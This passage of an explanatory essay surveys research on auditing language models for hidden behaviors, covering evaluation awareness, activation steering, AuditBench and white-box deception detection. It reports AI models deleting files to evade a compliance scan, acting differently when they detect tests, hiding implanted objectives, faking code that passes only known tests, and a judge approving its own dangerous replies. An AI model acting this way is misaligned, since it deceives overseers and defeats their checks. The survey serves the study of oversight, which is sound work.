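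One statement is also far from a theory that could answer any question about the network. The Alignment Research Center met this problem when it tried to state its main conjecture, roughly that every network has an explanation that allows deductive estimates at least as good as sampling. An "explanation" that simply contained the right number would satisfy that conjecture. The center therefore requires the explanation to support good answers to many questions, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. Keeping only the answers, without the explanation, would require a separate entry for each question, something like the list that Craig's theorem produces.

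If a behavior is simple, a short theory can still describe it without referring to the network's internals. "It outputs the largest number" is short, easy to search, and correct for 99.92% of lists of four. But it leaves out the roughly 13,000 lists that the average model gets wrong and gives no clue about where to find them. The account of the circuits suggests looking at lists of near-ties and lists of very small numbers. Developers worried about a hidden trigger would most want to know about the exceptions.

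Nobody has proved that a short theory of a large network must describe that network's own structure. Networks with different weights can give the same outputs, so a theory could describe a simpler calculation with the same results. The center built such a substitute by hand for the task that its 432-weight network performs. The substitute is right 99% of the time, which is more often than the trained network, so it doesn't reproduce all of the network's mistakes. Researchers also couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the substitute's parts. Even a perfect substitute would have intermediate steps of its own, and someone would have to show that it agreed with the network on every input. If there are too many inputs to run, the only known way to show this is to reason about how both of them work.

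So a searchable theory of a large network will probably have to describe some kind of structure, and the most practical place to find that structure is inside the network. Such a theory may not be short. The center expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, so a program would have to use it for them.

Even a full description of a network's structure might not let an auditor answer every question about it. If a network were triggered by any input for which SHA-256 gives a certain result, an auditor who understood the whole calculation could work out how rarely a random input would trigger it, but she couldn't find an input that did.

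## Models that recognise when they are being tested

An auditor's tests can miss a trigger systematically as well as by chance. If a model misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real, she won't see the misbehavior in any test that looks like a test. She wants to know what the model does in real use, but before release she can only imitate those conditions. If the model detects signs of the imitation, she hasn't managed to construct the input that matters most.

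Some researchers try to get around this by changing the model's internal activations. They look for a pattern associated with being tested, suppress it, and check whether the model then behaves worse.

### How often models notice

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so they may find a setting artificial even if it seemed realistic to earlier models.

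The article also cites a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases of real use, drawn from anonymized logs of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Depending on the model, the written reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse under test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry about the opposite. How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Overall, 46.1% of test attempts succeeded. The rate was 61.3% when the model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted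 in its input. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and real cases match only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a measure that doesn't depend on what a model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scores how strongly the internal evidence connects recognition of a test to a choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because they leave out cases where a model noticed a test but its choices didn't depend on that. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices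 were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

### Two formal results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about testers who see only behavior. It has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the model in finitely many situations.
2. A model can act on signs that go along with being tested.
3. Two possible models act identically in every situation the tester observes but differently in some others.

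She therefore cannot determine from her tests which of the two models she has, only that it is one that would pass them.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and it would be the same if the difference between the models depended on a password instead of on tests. Test recognition matters because if a model misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, and every test contains such a sign, running more tests will not reveal the misbehavior. Like the sampling bounds described earlier, the theorem limits what testers can learn but does not limit what a complete account of the network's inputs and outputs would contain.

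Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In tests, blue guardrails always line the safe path. In deployment, they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

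His example with a real language model is less convincing. He trained a small Llama model to print a "refuse" label when its instructions described an evaluation and a "comply" label when they described deployment. It printed the correct label for every new question as long as the instructions kept their original wording. When he reworded them, the share of correct labels fell to 15.9%, which he reports as a gap of 0.84. But the model printed no valid label at all for two thirds of the reworded instructions. When it did print one, it printed "refuse" 959 times out of 960, although about half of those instructions described deployment. The model had learned to respond to particular phrases, much like the planted triggers described earlier, rather than to the idea of a test.

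The second paper asks how far a model's behavior in tests and in deployment can diverge, given how much the inputs reveal about which is which. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives the bound

difference in average harm ≤ B × √(2I).

B is the most harm that one action can do. I is the mutual information between everything the model sees and whether it is under test. It is 0 if the input reveals nothing. If tests and real use are equally common and the model can always tell them apart, I is about 0.69.

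Suppose the only clue is a yes-or-no sign that is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and the average harm can differ by at most 0.2B. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.86B. If it is always right, the formula gives 1.18B, which adds no constraint because the difference can never exceed B.

The bound assumes that harm has a maximum, that tests make up a fixed share of all interactions, and that only the model's input can indicate whether it is being tested. It covers the worst case, a model that uses every clue, so a high value of I doesn't show that a given model behaves differently in tests. The bound also requires the same action to count as equally harmful in and out of tests. However, Santos-Grueiro's definition lets harm depend on the setting, so a model that acted identically in both could still have a large gap.

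In practice, *I* is nearly impossible to calculate for long inputs. It also reflects every difference between tests and real use, including differences in subject. If all the tests were about bank fraud and few users mentioned it, *I* would be high even for a model that treated bank fraud the same way in tests and in real use.

Santos-Grueiro also tried training models so that a probe could no longer read a given cue from their last layer. In one experiment, a Qwen model agreed with false claims when the prompt suggested the user believed in a flat Earth. As the training pressure increased, the probe's accuracy fell to chance well before the model stopped agreeing. So a developer can't rule out that a model is using test recognition just because a probe finds no sign of it.

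### Suppressing the representation of a test

Skinner described a chain from outside event to inner state to behavior. A tester who can't supply the event may still be able to set the inner state directly and observe the behavior. She can then learn how the model would behave in real use if the state she sets is close enough to the one real use would produce.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model often wrote that it was being tested, and almost never misbehaved when it did so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

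Anthropic's researchers looked for relevant directions in the model's activations in two ways. First, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features, to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehavior, several features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most during training. They chose four of these and added six related ones. Second, they made four contrast vectors by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as those for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

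They then steered the model away from each of these 14 directions while it worked through test scenarios. One set contained 100 honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The last column of the table shows the older model Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misbehavior, no steering | Misbehavior, with steering | Sonnet 4 |
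|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these interventions led to misbehavior. In one scenario, the model has been passing company techniques to students and can delete the files before a compliance scan, during a maintenance window when nobody will log the deletion. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. With one of the contrast vectors suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests the unsteered model may have recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic notes that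 the steering may just have made its reasoning worse.

The researchers also steered the model during 50 longer audits, in which another model played out the scenario. Suppressing some directions again increased misbehavior. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and stated that this violated the policy.

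An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and steering in some directions made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests probably accounts for part of the improvement during training, but that the final model had also improved in other ways.

### What random directions rule out

Pushing a network's activations far enough in any direction will damage it, and the damage alone might make a model delete files. Anthropic therefore also steered Sonnet 4.5 along ten random features, with pushes of the same size as for the chosen features. Mentions of tests fell less than with the chosen features, and the model didn't misbehave on any honeypot. So the size of the push alone doesn't explain the misbehavior.

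The control doesn't completely rule out damage to the model. A random feature may have little to do with the scenario, so pushing along it may disrupt the model less than an equal push along a direction the model is using. The random pushes also matched the features in size but not the contrast vectors, which kept their own lengths. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the text, and they excluded any garbled transcripts. The 8 to 9% rate is also the highest from 14 directions.

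The control doesn't rule out another possibility, that a direction represents both "this is a test" and "I should refuse". Suppressing that direction would then make the model refuse less even if its beliefs about being tested had no effect. Anthropic considered this unlikely, because its contrast sentences don't mention good or bad behavior and its features didn't seem to be about ethics.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found this mixture in another model, QwQ-32B. They collected reasoning in which the model said it was being tested, then looked for neurons whose activations were unusually high or low in the sentences that said so, compared with the rest of the same reasoning. Only 3 of those 147 sentences contained an explicit refusal. Across QwQ-32B and three versions of another model,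 OLMo 3, holding the 5,000 most distinctive neurons at their ordinary average reduced the rate of statements about being tested from between 12.6 and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons in the same layers had little effect, and accuracy on tests of general ability didn't change, which is evidence against general damage to the models.

The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often. On a set of questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%. Removing sentences about tests can't explain the drop, because the model wrote none on these questions even without the intervention.

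To find out what explained the drop in refusals, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' contribution along a known refusal direction. About half of the lost refusals came back, while statements about tests remained rare. The researchers estimate that the missing statements account for 4 to 10% of the drop and the refusal direction for 48 to 57%. Weaker unspoken recognition of tests can account for at most the remaining 39 to 47%, and possibly less, because refusal may also depend on directions that they didn't preserve.

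These results are for one model and may not carry over to Sonnet 4.5. But they weaken Anthropic's argument, because neurons identified using sentences about tests affected refusal directly.

The experiments on later Claude models leave the same uncertainty. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that suppression modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects elsewhere. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than for previous models, but still called it modest.

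Anthropic offered two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than tests suggest. The second is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and a suspicious request from a real user would trigger the same check. On the second reading, steering suppresses a suspicion that would be present in real use, so the extra misbehavior doesn't predict how the model would behave with real users.

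Steering can also remove too little of a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the same essay, it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on unspoken recognition. The rate of misbehavior under steering could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

There is some evidence that steering can work. Researchers can train a model to behave differently under test, so that they know in advance how it behaves in deployment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work with such models. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, steering made one of these models behave under test more as it did in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a sign of the test. But a difference that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to find and switch off than one that arose by itself.

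Anthropic also checked whether its features predicted the model's behavior without steering. It ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. The states the researchers suppressed therefore seem somewhat connected to the model's natural behavior, but they explain only a small part of it.

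### Inputs that a tester can't supply

A complete account of a model's inputs and outputs already covers its behaviour in deployment, because any evidence that a situation is real has to reach the model through its input. If a test input matches a real one token for token, the model will give the same output probabilities for both. Steering adds nothing to this account, because an activation pattern that no input produces doesn't affect what the unaltered model does.

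All of this is true, and testers can sometimes use it. thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that some of that model's tests could have occurred in identical form in real use, and that the model improved on those too. A developer can also replay recorded conversations to a new model and see exactly how it would have replied.

A tester with a complete table of a model's inputs and outputs would still have to know which entries describe deployment. She doesn't know what users will ask next year, or what will be in the files and emails of a company that hasn't yet bought the model. Recordings of an older model's use are also less helpful when a model acts over many steps. If the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, the recording doesn't include the result, so the tester has to invent one. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that inconsistencies in such invented results can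 reveal a simulation, even one built from real conversations.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but then they have to judge whether the model was fooled. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that this model more often said it was being tested than other recent models did. Anthropic responded with trial use inside the company and with sandboxes (closed-off working environments) that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. A model's silence isn't enough to confirm that belief, since Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, doesn't always say so when it recognizes a test. Activations might help by showing whether a sandbox produces patterns typical of tests or of real use.

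Testers can also change what a model believes through its input, which avoids putting the network into an artificial state. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest, without any use of the model's activations, that Fable 5.2's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. The 34% also comes from a test, which the model may sometimes have recognized, so it doesn't measure how often the model cheats in real use.

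Adding a sign of a test is easier than removing every sign. A tester can tell a model that it is not being tested, but few real users would say this, so the statement may make the model suspicious. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to print a marker when it recognizes a test without saying so. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A model built for this purpose may believe such statements more readily than other models would.

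Once a model is in use, developers can compare its behavior there with its behavior in tests, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but by then users have already been exposed to whatever the model does. Hsu and Arnesen's result also shows a possible limit of steering experiments. If a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is measuring, suppressing a general representation of being tested may not predict even whether the model will behave better or worse in real use.

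A tester would be unable to produce some inputs even if she knew what they should contain. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input includes a digital signature that nobody but a certain bank can produce. The complete account includes inputs with valid signatures, but the tester can't create these inputs. If she finds an activation that records whether the signature is valid, she can set it to "valid" and run the model. If the later layers use no other information about the signature, the model will do what it would do for the bank. She would have to establish this by working out how the network uses that activation, because checking it directly would require a valid signature.

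## Finding hidden behaviors in 56 test models, with and without access to internals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often it worked out what was unusual about a model. Some of the tools that use the model's internals helped, and some made the investigator succeed less often. This happened even though a tester who can read and change a model's activations can still run every test that needs only inputs and outputs.

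### Models that don't admit what they do

The 56 test models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Others respond to impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

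Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior.

Many of the models then admitted the behavior when asked, which a model competently hiding something wouldn't do. So the researchers had another AI system try to extract confessions, rewrote the confessions as innocent replies, and trained the models on those replies. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and those models confessed even less. The 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviors, two ways of implanting them, and two ways of suppressing confessions.

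The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the test model and set that model's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the hidden behavior. It investigated each test model 16 times with each tool.

The tools were of three kinds:

- Black-box tools prompt the model in unusual ways. Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation. A fourth tool, Petri, supplies summaries of conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehavior.
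- Assisted black-box tools add a second AI model to prefilling, user sampling or text completion. It writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator gets all the replies.
- White-box tools read or change activations. Sparse autoencoders list the features active at each token, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, describe them in sentences. The logit lens shows which tokens a middle layer would predict if it were the last layer. Two steering tools push the model toward honesty or toward confessing.

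These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and whose only training against confessing used the rewritten confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had the same training against confessing but had learned their behavior from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the models that confessed least, the investigator did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained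 on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

The best black-box tool, assisted text completion, was uneven too. It succeeded in over 80% of investigations of models trained on documents but, given its overall average, in only about 31% of investigations of the others. A model that learned about PRISM-4 from documents may continue a raw text with something much like those documents. That output is evidence, but it shows what the model has read more directly than how it treats users. On the models that had learned from conversations and confessed least, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

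### Evidence the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, regardless of whether the investigator succeeded with it. Often a tool produced a good clue but the investigator still failed. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never used it. When it had prefilling, it often began the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools avoided these problems by trying many prompts automatically, which probably explains much of their lead.

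Other tools distracted the investigators. Compared with investigators that had only chat, those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as the idea that the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering models toward honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigators followed up on these false confessions.

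Finally, a clue may not suggest the right hypothesis to someone who doesn't already know the answer. For the models that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for solutions written to fit the tests. Evidence from outputs had the same problem: Petri's summaries clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the investigator interpreted this as flattery.

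White-box clues sometimes helped the investigator find a hidden behavior. Some of the models were skeptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. For one of these, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behavior in 15 runs with each of two assisted black-box tools.

### Which side the test favors

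AuditBench favors behavioral search because the researchers deliberately made the hidden behaviors visible in outputs. They ran every model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and every model displayed it more than the original Llama did. So for each model, some ordinary questions would reveal the behavior, and an investigator that tried enough varied questions would probably come across one. AuditBench has no models whose behavior is not yet visible, such as one that plans to seize its company's servers but is waiting for a better opportunity.

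The same is true of other successful audits. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with test models found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

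AuditBench also gave the investigator less control over the autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens than over the assisted black-box tools. The first three always returned results for the same 50 general questions, while the black-box tools accepted hints from the investigator and wrote new prompts to match. If a model behaves oddly only with Anthropic's researchers, its activations on a general question may contain no sign of it. An activation oracle that could read the model's activations on the new prompts might have done better.

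However, implanting a behavior by fine-tuning makes it easier to find inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behavior that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. The implanting method also affects how well black-box tools work. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on test models that readily described their own bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

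AuditBench shows that a fairly weak investigator looking for an implanted habit gained more from a large supply of varied prompts than from the white-box tools it had. This doesn't establish that outputs are generally better evidence than internals. Sheshadri and colleagues expect a tool's setup to matter less as investigators improve.

### A hidden motive behind visible habits

An earlier test, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, had a harder target. In this auditing game, four teams of people investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers often use in place of human raters to score a chatbot's replies during training.

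*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of all reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

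Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective, and that the team that failed had only black-box access. This may be weaker evidence for the value of internals than it seems, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier versions of this task depended crucially on access to the training data. AI investigators that later took the teams' place succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the test model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly by helping them search for those documents.

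Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a tool that had never been trained on those documents. The tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two networks. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction, in the hope that the text will also describe what the activation represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with this tool and no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

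In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's description of the activations, which identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The output showed the chocolate but not the reason for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this kind of gap, since many motives would fit the same habits. An investigator who suspected the right motive could have tested it through behavior, for instance by telling the model about a new flaw in reward models and checking whether the model began to exploit that flaw. The hard part was thinking of the motive, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes suggested it.

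Two features of the experiment helped the autoencoder. First, to win, an investigator had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws. A tool that reads activations is suited to showing what a model knows, and the researchers had added a grading rule that gave credit for such evidence. Second, the autoencoder's two networks began as copies of the test model, so their weights already contained what it had learned from the documents. This second advantage isn't artificial, because a company auditing its own model could build the tool the same way.

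In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single small change to the weights that made each copy describe its own behavior. They then applied this change to models with unknown behaviors. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The figures for the older tools differ from those above, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in some of their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

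With the correction, responses from a replica of the 2025 model disclosed 16 of its 52 possible habits, compared with two without it. They never stated the underlying objective, even with the correction.

### Behavior that nobody implanted

All these results come from models that researchers had tampered with. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead at odd behavior that had arisen by itself. For example, when Google's Gemma model explained a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrote in 26 of 30 replies that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually gives numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

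Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior. The predictor always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This was true for both models studied in the main experiment and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better ways to use each tool, without success.

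The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but almost never connected them. In cases where changing that part of the prompt affected the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output identified it as a cause only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools had worked well on implanted behaviors. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though the prompt doesn't mention it. But "max" and "min" were in the prompt, along with hundreds of other words, and the investigator needed to know which ones mattered.

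The researchers acknowledge that their study has an obvious limit, since anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens without a tool. They also didn't let the predictor change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. They see the result mainly as a bad sign for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model silently recognized a test. *Pando* (2026) also reports negative results from a simpler setting, in which an investigator saw ten of a model's yes-or-no decisions and had to predict the rest with or without white-box tools.

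In one real audit, reading activations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the reason an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with replies still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues object that Claude Opus could guess this cause, and those in three other published cases, from a description of the behavior alone. So the tool may have helped without being necessary.

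Natural language autoencoders also produce false statements. Their output sometimes includes quotes that don't appear in the conversation, and a false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that extended training can make it worse at some auditing tasks, although their changes to the method improved it and reduced its false claims.

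### How far to rely on internals

Researchers who know this evidence still disagree about where to put their effort. FAR.AI, a research organization, favors white-box methods for detecting lies. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that a model could learn to deny bad intentions by reflex, but that lying only when it won't get caught probably requires it to represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving. A linear probe might then read those representations, and because it has no goals, it can't be recruited to help with the deception. A trusted AI model could check the suspect's outputs instead, but a model strong enough to do this may itself be untrustworthy, and a weaker one may be easy to fool. FAR.AI built examples of both problems. One of its models accurately judged whether replies were dangerous,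 except that it always approved its own replies about biological weapons.

Some of FAR.AI's evidence is weaker than this argument. To show that outputs may contain no trace of a secret goal, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and to deny having this goal. Questioning the model about its goals reveals nothing, but a tester who asks it about physics will see the word every time. FAR.AI also cites the failure of black-box methods to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, but according to Shenoy and colleagues, white-box probes failed too in what appears to be the same study. FAR.AI names generalization as a major open problem, because a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another.

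Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to believe that looking inside was the only realistic way to detect deception in very capable AI systems, because a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He now thinks that interpretability also falls short of the standard applied to behavioral methods in this argument. Networks pack many concepts into overlapping patterns of activation, and even the best tools for separating them leave errors, so an investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda doubts that either approach will give highly reliable protection against systems far more intelligent than people without major breakthroughs, which AI researchers might make.

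Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. Interpretability can add a lot even if it is often wrong, as long as it tends to fail in different cases from the other methods. He also thinks people underrate what developers can do without access to internals, such as asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or editing a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested. One worry about relying on such methods is that companies train the outputs of commercial models much more heavily than researchers train those of test models. A commercial model may therefore have learned to sound harmless far more thoroughly than any model in AuditBench.

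Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* addresses a different question, which is what evidence would persuade people to take costly steps such as withdrawing a model or spending much more on safety. Redwood, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, doubts that a suspicious reading from a probe would ever be enough. It expects the evidence will have to include some behavior that people can understand and recognize as bad.

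Internals could still help testers find that behavior, for instance by leading them to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful. Testers would have to avoid searching too hard, though, because with enough effort they might make any model look bad. Internals could also support one explanation of an act over another, such as sabotage over a mistake. Employees who do trust the probe could add precautions before anyone else is convinced.

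The models that were skeptical of AI regulation are an example of how this might work. The sparse autoencoder listed features for regulation and for criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The model's answers showed the bias, and people could read them without trusting the autoencoder. In the diamond-in-the-vault case, there might be no such answers to read. If a method based on the predictor's activations indicated that a plan would lose the diamond, but nobody could follow how it reached that result, Redwood Research thinks the warning would probably not prompt a strong response, even if the method had very good theoretical and experimental support.
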